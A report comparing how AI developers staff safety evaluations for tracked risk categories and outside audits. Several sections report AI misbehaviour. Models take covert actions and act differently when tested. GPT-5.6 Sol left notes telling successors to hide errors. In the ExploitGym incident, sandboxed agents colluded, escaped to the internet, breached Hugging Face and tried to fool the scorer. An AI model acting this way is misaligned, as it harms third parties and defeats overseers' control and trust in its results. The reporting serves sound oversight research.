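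xAI's framework includes harmful manipulation as a risk category, but has no separate passage on tests and protections for it, as it does for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Someone at the company may well be working on manipulation, but the framework doesn't explain what xAI will do about it.

xAI sorts its tests and protections differently from its risks. It looks at how easily people can abuse a model, whether the model has worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and whether it has abilities that are useful for both good and harm. A test of jailbreak resistance is relevant to both weapons and cyberattacks, so this scheme would suit teams organized by method better than one team for each risk. xAI says it designates "risk owners", who are responsible for reducing particular risks and watching for incidents, but it doesn't say who they are.

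### What is known about xAI's safety staff

xAI did have a safety team. When Norman Mu left, he wrote on X that he had led the team through the company's first risk management framework, its first model cards (reports on individual models) and several rounds of safety training. Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour, also left. Their roles followed stages of work on the model more than the two risk categories that xAI had at the time.

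Responsibility for safety was less specialized at higher levels. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jimmy Ba, a co-founder, led both research and safety until he announced his departure in February 2026. The next day Musk presented a new structure with four main areas, all of them products: Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, video generation, and Macrohard, a software company run by AI agents. He told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

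Former employees described xAI's safety work in much stronger terms. In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, one told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at the company. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports a former employee's claim that xAI had no safety at all, and that Musk pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. These sources are unnamed and had recently left, so they may have been angry. The claim that xAI had no safety at all is also hard to take literally, since Mu described several rounds of safety training.

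Musk said the reorganization was meant to speed up the company's work and had required it to part with some people. He addressed the missing safety team in a reply on X, saying that safety was everyone's job and dismissing separate safety departments as powerless bodies that exist to reassure outsiders. He gave Tesla and SpaceX as examples of companies without such departments. His reply reads more like a defence of having no separate team than a denial that the team had gone.

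Musk has a point about powerless departments. Google DeepMind has also spread frontier safety work across many teams, but it kept specialists. If xAI has no specialists of its own, it presumably relies on outsiders or public tests.

In a lawsuit, former xAI engineer Devin Kim gives another account of the period before the reorganization. Kim joined the company in 2024 and was soon promoted to a leadership position. He claims he repeatedly complained that xAI neglected safety. He also says that Ba, his supervisor, rejected the safety mechanisms he wanted and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to company leaders. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

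Kim's claims are allegations, and he is seeking damages. He says Musk expected proper safety testing and Ba ignored Musk's wishes, whereas the unnamed former employee blamed Musk himself. If Kim is right, the person in charge of safety was also the main obstacle to it, and a longer list of risk categories would not have helped.

Kim sued a few months after a global uproar over people using Grok to digitally undress others in photographs, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). None of the four categories that xAI published later that month names this harm. A team assigned only those categories could do its job well without having clear responsibility for one of the company's most public failures.

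### Microsoft's division by function

Microsoft divides much of its safety work by function. The Office of Responsible AI, created in 2019, sets rules for the whole company and reviews sensitive uses of AI. The AI Red Team, formed in 2018, attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, including ordinary security flaws and harmful output. Neither group is limited to one kind of harm.

Microsoft AI, the division Mustafa Suleyman has led since 2024, builds the company's own models. In November 2025 Suleyman announced a superintelligence team there and promised to build systems that stay under human control. This made safety part of the mandate of a team that develops models. It is unclear how Microsoft AI divides safety work among its staff, or when it has to hand a model over to the AI Red Team.

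In its February 2025 Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft tracks chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy, which overlaps with what Meta and xAI call loss of control. Microsoft's AI Red Team may test for all three, but this is a guess based on the team's function.

Microsoft has also reduced its Ethics and Society team, according to ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*, which described the team as one of the key divisions for responsible AI research. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, the central body for rules and reviews.

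### Whether similar categories came with similar teams

Meta, xAI and Microsoft all list weapons, cyberattacks and some form of loss of control as risks, but as far as is publicly known, they organize their safety work very differently. Meta makes one director responsible for every category, xAI mentions risk owners without naming them, and Microsoft has company-wide groups for rules and testing. None of the three has publicly described a team like Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which has an explicit list of risks, or OpenAI's original Preparedness team.

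This is only weak evidence that the teams don't exist. Meta could have a dozen biologists it never mentions, and a company has good reasons not to publicize which employees know how its models might help someone build a weapon.

xAI doubled its list of categories in June 2026, after several of its known safety leaders had left and Musk had reorganized the company around products. It may have hired replacements since then, but the longer list came from a European code, not from a larger safety team. Publishing a category takes far less effort than hiring experts and giving them time to test a model.

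In the table, "unknown" means that no team has been identified for a category, not that no one works on it.

| Developer | Published categories | Team named for each category | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Chemical and biological; cybersecurity; loss of control | Unknown for all three; the Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for the whole process | April 2026 |
| xAI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; offensive cybersecurity; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Unknown for all four; unnamed "risk owners" | June 2026 |
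| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy | Unknown for all three; the AI Red Team tests systems for many kinds of harm | February 2025 |

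## How a tracked risk category gets an evaluation owner

xAI's longer list of risks shows how little a category does by itself. Before a tracked category can affect a release, someone has to work out how the harm could happen, decide how much ability is too much, build tests, run them and report the results. The team answerable for those tests is the category's evaluation owner. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all describe the procedure in their safety frameworks, mostly without identifying the team.

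### The steps from category to safeguard

The procedure begins when a company writes a category into its framework. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and advises the leadership on them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of implementing the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Google looks for new severe risks as part of its continuing research, using internal risk lists and experts as well as outside studies.

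Developers also borrow from each other at this stage. OpenAI says Meta's framework informed its five conditions for a tracked category, and it notes that two of its main reports parallel Anthropic's. This may explain some of the resemblance between the companies' lists.

The next step is to draw up threat scenarios, which describe how someone could turn an ability into severe harm. At OpenAI, SAG "reviews and approves these threat models", which draw on information from "across OpenAI teams and external experts", but OpenAI doesn't name the people who write them. Google has written specific scenarios for each of its four risk domains. Anthropic sets out its scenarios in a Risk Report, which covers all its publicly deployed models and appears every three to six months.

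The scenarios then determine the threshold. Google identifies the main paths to severe harm and sets each critical level at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one. It also sets an earlier "alert threshold", because a model might otherwise pass the critical level between two rounds of testing. OpenAI picks test scores in advance that would indicate a crossing, but the Safety Advisory Group also considers other evidence, such as how sound the test was. Anthropic wrote that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests would determine whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its testers can therefore replace a test that has become too easy, but outsiders will find it harder to notice if the company drops an inconvenient one.

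The clause on building the tests, "Our team develops or adopts evaluations", is the vaguest in OpenAI's 2025 procedure. In 2023 the company had assigned this job to the Preparedness team by name. The difference became important in August 2026, when OpenAI disputed a Financial Times report that it had disbanded the team in July (relayed in *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin, 2026). The 2025 framework can't help settle the dispute, because its wording allows OpenAI to move the tests to almost any group.

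OpenAI uses two kinds of test. Scalable evaluations are automated so the company can repeat them as it releases models more often. Deep dives check the automated results with slower methods, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since refusals could hide what it can do. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

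Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, and repeats it for later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. For automated AI research, it may also use evidence of how much its models speed up its own work, because it considers outsiders unlikely to put more effort into such research than it does. Some of the evidence for this category would therefore come from the people building the models.

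At OpenAI, evaluation results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether a model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. At Anthropic, "internal subject matter experts" assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Other employees look for weaknesses in it before it goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. At Google, a model that reaches a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that its remaining risk is acceptable.

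Safeguards usually require another team. OpenAI describes them in a Safeguards Report, which lists the protections against each way the harm could happen and the evidence that they work. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap has goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Those headings resemble the company's departments much more than its risk categories, so Anthropic seems to organize this part of the work by function.

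| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a category | Safety Advisory Group recommends; leadership decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; board approves | No team named |
| Approve threat scenarios | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, as part of the Risk Report | No team named |
| Build and run tests | "Our team" | "Internal subject matter experts" | No team named; "internal and external experts" help analyse a model that reaches an alert threshold |
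| Write the report | No author named | The same experts | No author named |
| Provide safeguards | No team named | No team named | No team named |

The Google column describes its chapter on risk management. According to a footnote there, an "appropriate governance function" can approve a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, without a full assessment.

OpenAI and Anthropic are much more specific about reviewers than about testers. One harmless explanation is that companies reorganize often and would have to revise the framework each time. But the lack of detail about testers also means that a category can lose its evaluation owner without the company breaking any published rule.

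### From the 2023 scorecard to the 2025 reports

OpenAI used to report test results on a scorecard. In its first framework, in December 2023, it planned to rate each model's current risk in every tracked category as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards and once after. OpenAI had said it would not release a model that presented more than a medium risk, according to Fortune (2025). A model rated high in cybersecurity could therefore qualify for release if its safeguards lowered the rating to medium.

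The second rating was the weak point. OpenAI reran the ability tests on the protected model, a method it called a "flawed approach" in 2025. A model that has learned to refuse the test questions will score badly on them, but a low score is little evidence that a determined user couldn't get around the refusals.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the two ratings with two reports. The Capabilities Report covers what the model can do without protections. The Safeguards Report covers each protection separately, and the evidence might include how easily red-teamers find a jailbreak, how fast the company fixes one, or whether a banned user can return under a new account. The first report mainly requires experts in biology or hacking, while the second requires people who run classifiers and investigate accounts, so the change probably made it easier to give the two jobs to different teams.

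OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its Preparedness work. It also shifted priority from safety drills to continuous red-teaming. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* presented the new version as having a sharper focus and stronger requirements. Fortune reported that some outside experts praised the clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, had concerns.

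Risk categories shape testing teams, but the practical needs of testing also helped determine some of the 2025 category changes. OpenAI split its model autonomy category partly because self-improvement required different tests from other kinds of autonomy. It also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a new, lower tier called Research Categories, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

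Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised their lists too. Google DeepMind has published four versions since May 2024. The first had categories for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to a summary of Google DeepMind (2024) in a database of AI policies. The second covered misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims, according to a summary of Google DeepMind (2025).

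| Developer | Earlier categories or thresholds | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | April 2025: dropped persuasion; made self-improvement a tracked category; moved replication, nuclear and radiological risks to Research Categories |
| Anthropic | September 2023: thresholds included autonomous replication | October 2024: turned replication into a checkpoint and added automated AI research. February 2026: rewrote the policy. July 2026: revised the automated research threshold |
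| Google DeepMind | May 2024: autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine learning research | February 2025: added deceptive alignment. September 2025: added harmful manipulation. April 2026: added lower thresholds for some risks |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave autonomous replication less prominence. Anthropic decided that its original capability threshold didn't justify stricter protections, and OpenAI thought the threat scenarios for replication were not yet mature enough to make it a tracked category. Google no longer has a separate domain for autonomy. Whoever owned the replication evaluations at each company may therefore no longer have a tracked category, though people there could still be running the tests.

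OpenAI explained its August 2026 rewrite of the Preparedness Framework by saying that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* described the plan more mildly, as an effort to evolve the framework, so it was unclear how much would change.

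In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI still linked to that version when it rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, so the rating seems to have come before the update. The existing rules required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI described Astra's safeguards in the same announcement as the rating, so the people protecting the model had to work to a standard that was still being developed.

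### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI said it removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025 because the risk did not meet its conditions for tracking and because many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. It didn't specify which conditions persuasion failed. The most likely ones are severity and speed, since a gradual shift in voters' opinions is hard to express in deaths or dollars and may be reversible.

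Several policies and activities took over parts of the subject:

- The Model Spec rules out using OpenAI's products to manipulate political views, and the company built safeguards to support that rule.
- A separate policy bans the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying.
- Staff investigate misuse after release, including influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion.
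- Researchers continue to study how persuasive the models are and how they affect users' emotional well-being.
- OpenAI helps to steer C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where images and other media come from, and it has supported state bills on the same problem in Florida and California.

OpenAI did not name a team for any of this work. The threat intelligence team probably handles many of the investigations, since the company cited one of that team's reports as an example and the team had already worked on election abuse in 2024. Researchers outside that team presumably conduct the studies. If so, a risk that once had a single evaluation owner now has at least two partial owners, and neither has a published duty to test a model's persuasiveness before release.

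Persuasion left the tracked list without becoming a Research Category, so the framework also no longer required anyone to send the Safety Advisory Group results about it. Nuclear risk left the list at the same time but became a Research Category, so the group still receives periodic reviews of it. OpenAI also still checks whether its models refuse to help with nuclear weapons.

Pre-release tests of persuasion itself had reportedly ended, but some testing continued in related areas. For example, OpenAI's emotional reliance test covers one way a chatbot can influence people.

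Legal requirements then led OpenAI to address part of the persuasion risk again. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers harmful manipulation, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The company prefers to handle much of this risk by monitoring after release, so the earlier persuasion tests may not have returned.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026 with its new frontier model, has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, slightly more than on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These pages cover threat scenarios, an assessment against the critical level and independent external testing. However, the chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation, which may be reasonable if the model was far enough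 from the threshold.

OpenAI and Google were dealing with much the same risk at much the same time, but Google required an assessment of it before release and OpenAI apparently did not. This is fairly good evidence that a company's published list of risk categories affects who tests what. The causation could also run the other way, since OpenAI may have removed the category because its testers already found it unproductive.

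### Biological and chemical weapons at three developers

Biological and chemical weapons appear on all three lists, so they allow a closer comparison of testers, reviewers and outside experts.

OpenAI's biology tests follow five stages of making and using a weapon: having the idea, acquiring materials, producing the agent in quantity, preparing it for use and releasing it. The tests check whether the model can provide useful information, such as how to solve a laboratory problem, and whether it can act directly, for example by ordering materials online. OpenAI says "domain experts" developed the tests but doesn't specify whether those experts are employees.

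OpenAI thinks biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones, so it prioritizes biology tests and uses their results to judge chemical risk too. This saves work, but the chemical half of the category may have no real evaluation owner as a result. A model could conceivably be much better at chemistry than at biology, and the biology tests might not reveal this.

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group must review the results in every biology report, and it may ask independent experts for an opinion. If the group wants deeper testing, OpenAI works with outside testers "when available and feasible", so outside review is not guaranteed.

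Anthropic has two thresholds, which differ mainly in the kind of attacker. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons. The higher one concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of leading doctoral programmes that is trying to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit.

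These thresholds affect who must take part in the tests. Anthropic could test the lower one with volunteers who have ordinary scientific training, comparing those who use the model with those who don't. It would need people who can tell whether a model matches a top specialist to test the higher one. Anthropic thinks there may be only hundreds of such specialists in the world, so finding qualified judges could be one of the harder parts of the test.

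Anthropic identified the Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science as testers in 2024, but its current policy mentions only subject matter experts. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback, but it has to complete a full external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a report has major redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. An alarming biology result would not by itself require a full external review, even though biology results are among those a company has the best reasons to redact.

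The Argon report shows a recent use of the procedure. In the weapons section, Google starts with threat scenarios, then assesses the model against both its critical and lower thresholds, and then covers additional tests and independent outside testing. It also examines whether the model recognized the tests or deliberately underperformed on them. Separate sections cover the safeguards, including how well they resist attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons.

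Several Google teams probably contributed to this work, including the responsibility staff and Gemini Safety. Anca Dragan, whose organization included Gemini Safety, co-wrote the public account of the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). That suggests her organization was accountable for at least some of the results, but it doesn't establish who ran the biology tests.

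In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the length of Google's 217-page report but found that many of its scores lacked the context needed to interpret them. He also noted that Google could not rule out that the model had reached several thresholds, and that the model was much more aware than its predecessors of when it was being tested. If a model can recognize a biology test, biologists can't vouch for the result without help from people who study whether models behave differently under observation, normally the alignment team.

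### Whether the list draws effort away from other risks

Critics could object that tracked categories take attention from other risks. A test with a deadline and someone formally assigned to read the results will usually get done, while open-ended work can wait. The list also favours risks that testers know how to measure, since measurability is one of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk. A common harm that is hard to test could therefore remain without an owner, even though that difficulty is why it most needs research.

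Anthropic's early experience partly supports this. Its first policy required a full set of tests every three months. Anthropic later found that this schedule "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing". It extended the interval to six months in October 2024.

Anthropic (2026) also publicly reports where its tests fell short in that first year. One set was three days late because the teams were still improving it. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The lapses are evidence that routine testing can take the place of better testing of the same risks, a slightly different problem from neglecting risks that are not on the list.

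OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy in 2025 fits the objection better, because no launch test covered it. But OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before launch without making it a tracked category, so the Preparedness Framework did not cause the omission.

The developers mainly answer that the frameworks were never meant to cover all their safety work. OpenAI says it also deals with many less severe harms, and that it set a high bar so the worst risks would get "attention commensurate with their magnitude". Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, and wants to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. Google says its framework complements its wider responsibility work.

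These answers show that other work exists, but not that enough people work on it. OpenAI even assumes that attention is limited when it justifies the high bar, and the critics start from the same assumption.

The companies also have ways to add risks they missed. OpenAI uses its Research Categories for possible future additions, and Google continues to look for new domains. In April 2026 Google also introduced lower thresholds for some risks, explained in an update to its post on the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). These measures help with risks that nearly qualify, but they do little for bias or everyday fraud, because OpenAI's Research Categories still concern severe harm and Google's lower thresholds apply only to weapons, machine learning research, and misalignment.

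Comparing staffing before and after a risk joined or left a list would best test the objection, but the developers don't publish those figures. Cybersecurity at Anthropic is a counterexample, because it has no threshold of its own in the company's current policy but is one of the Frontier Red Team's main subjects. Governments and customers care a lot about cyberattacks, which probably helps keep that work staffed. Staffing for a risk that concerns them less, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, may rely more on the risk being included in the release tests.

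## Separate red teams for misuse and for misalignment

A company that gives biology tests to one team and misalignment tests to another also separates two methods. Misuse tests measure how much a model could do for a determined person, while misalignment tests measure what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. People skilled in one method often have little training in the other, and in July 2026 OpenAI encountered a failure that involved both.

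### Ability and inclination

A misuse red team starts from a person who wants to do harm and works out which steps that person would find hard. The team needs specialists, because outsiders can't easily tell a useful answer from one that only sounds expert. It also needs a comparison with people who work without the model, because a success rate alone doesn't show how much the model helped. Suppose 30 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a chatbot's help, and 28 out of another 100 complete it with only a search engine. Testers call the difference "uplift", and here it would be only two percentage points.

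Government institutes supply some of the expertise. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's experts found two previously unknown security flaws that they at first thought were useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent itself, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. Experts who knew only computer security might well have stopped after judging the flaws useless.

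A misalignment red team tests how a model behaves without an attacker. It gives the model ordinary work and an opportunity to lie, cheat or sabotage, then counts how often the model takes it. The situation has to be realistic, since a model that recognizes a test may change its behaviour. For this reason, Shah and Farquhar's team at Google DeepMind built its honeypot tests from real deployment situations. In some of the team's tests, Gemini behaved worse when it noticed it was being tested, because it treated the exercise as a test of strategic skill.

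Misalignment testers also study the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, because they often can't tell from behaviour alone whether the model acted on an unwanted goal or a misunderstanding.

Misuse testers switch off refusals and filters and give the model plenty of computing time, while misalignment testers usually want the model roughly as people will use it. These settings are nearly opposite, so one test can't easily cover both risks. This is probably the best practical reason for having two teams.

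### A hacking benchmark and a scheming study

ExploitGym is a misuse test for cybersecurity. Each of its 898 tasks gives a model a piece of software with a known weakness. The model has to turn the weakness into a working attack and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it ran the benchmark without its usual filters and let some models reason for far longer than its products allow. Models have solved 700 of the tasks at least once. This count measures the best that models have managed, not how often they succeed or how much a human attacker would gain from their help.

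OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports a misalignment study with Apollo Research, an outside group that specializes in AI systems that only pretend to be aligned. The researchers put models in simulated situations and counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to its task. They found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

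They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. Covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, though some serious failures remained. OpenAI acknowledged that the models may have become better at recognizing tests, which could account for part of the improvement. The method also depends on researchers being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

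Google DeepMind has automated some of this work with a tool called Gram, which looks specifically for sabotage. It uses more realistic conversations than the auditing tool it is based on and is designed to isolate the cause of any misbehaviour. Shah and Farquhar think these changes make the results more useful for decisions, but they are less sure that automated audits in general matter for the most extreme risks.

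### How a hacking test became an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, which it intended to isolate from the internet and from one another. But the agents shared access to Artifactory, a store of software packages, where they found a way to leave each other messages. They then found a flaw that let them reach the internet.

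In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure by using login credentials that people had left exposed online and exploiting weaknesses in its systems.

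Nobody had asked the agents to join the attack, and their reasoning shows that they recognized it as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the other agents' research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". So a test of what the model could do for a criminal produced a serious case of misalignment that involved no criminal.

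OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. This second explanation fits the details better. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so stolen answers would have added little. They held back because they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts to see how they got the flag.

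As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. The benchmark would then have counted cheating as hacking skill, which means a team that measures only ability can get even that measurement wrong.

The benchmark contributed to the problem. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of ExploitGym but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of them are probably impossible. Capability testers learn little from an impossible task, but it is a good way for alignment researchers to provoke cheating, and Anthropic has since built an unsolvable hacking challenge for that purpose.

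### Who ran the test and who dealt with the result

OpenAI does not name the team that ran the evaluation or the people who approved running it with reduced safeguards. It is therefore unclear whether its Preparedness team, which it denied having disbanded that summer, was involved.

OpenAI has disclosed more about what its staff noticed beforehand. Around 26 May an unnamed internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and its message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. The responders took it offline and rebuilt it, and the company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

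Even then, according to OpenAI, its incident response leaders did not know that the message board existed or understand what it meant. Staff had seen it at least twice. This looks more like a failure to pass on information than a failure to detect it, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) rightly describes the signs as both missed and not acted on.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating a separate alert about agents attacking its infrastructure, and the next day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI credits its Security team with tracing an outside account that the agents had used to store material. It credits most of the containment only to "responders", who closed the message board and removed the administrator accounts that agents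 had created. OpenAI also blocked the benchmark from running, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model.

OpenAI divided the outside investigation by type of failure. In updates to its first disclosure, it said the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to determine what the models had done inside the companies' networks (OpenAI, 2026). METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined why the models had done it.

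For the behavioural part, two METR employees and one Redwood employee spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators said it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they had marked a redaction. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis.

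The METR assessment was unlikely to establish which internal team was at fault, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to exclude the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and of its own investigation. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has separately argued that investigators should study such root causes, which could take weeks or months. The wider pattern is now also a legal question. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleged that the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

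OpenAI concluded that this kind of behaviour does not always fit "traditional safety or security incident categories". It is adding a misalignment procedure to its existing incident plan, which will specify which teams must respond and who may pause the work. OpenAI had not already specified these roles, which is fairly good evidence that responsibility had been unclear.

### Four outside assessors inside OpenAI

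OpenAI had long sorted outside testing by type of risk. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists outside tests of GPT-5 in areas such as scheming, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and in November the company announced agreements with four organizations, all of which work on alignment and safeguards. OpenAI did not ask any of them to measure how well its models can hack or help with a biological weapon.

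| Assessor | Task | Known length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls | Four months, with six people | OpenAI chooses the staff they may interview and may withhold some information |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | Covers one training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
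| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Sees selected tests and models; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Use interpretability to monitor and debug training runs | – | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; exact access unclear |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides Apollo's task into four questions: whether training rewards subversion by the models, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when employees use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Concern that models might influence their successors has some basis. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from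 users. Apollo can publish its conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable.

Apollo's rules for interviews are stricter. In an explanation quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo says it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These rules protect readers against rumours, but they also give OpenAI some control over evidence that might embarrass it.

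METR may set its own priorities within the training run, and it will look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors missed. The two organizations have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the monitors.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce is unusually frank about the terms. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. Transluce wrote that the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access, and it intends to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

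Critics mostly objected to the gap between Altman's promise and these terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company dismissed him, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that a truly independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what investigators see. (Its parent organization is suing OpenAI.)

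OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for important safety claims.

Both sides are partly right, because how useful the access is depends on the question. Raw reasoning and training data may be enough to find out whether a model schemes, but they are much less useful for finding out why on-call staff let a test continue in June. That would require conversations and internal messages. Zvi noted that none of the four tasks includes checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

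### Whether one team should do both

The Hugging Face incident is a weak argument for merging misuse and misalignment red teams. OpenAI hasn't said who ran the evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether a boundary between teams caused the failure. Results also depend heavily on the test setting. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often models tried to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production setup and instructions. A team that studied only the stripped-down model would have badly overestimated the danger to customers, and one that studied only the product could have missed the danger inside the company.

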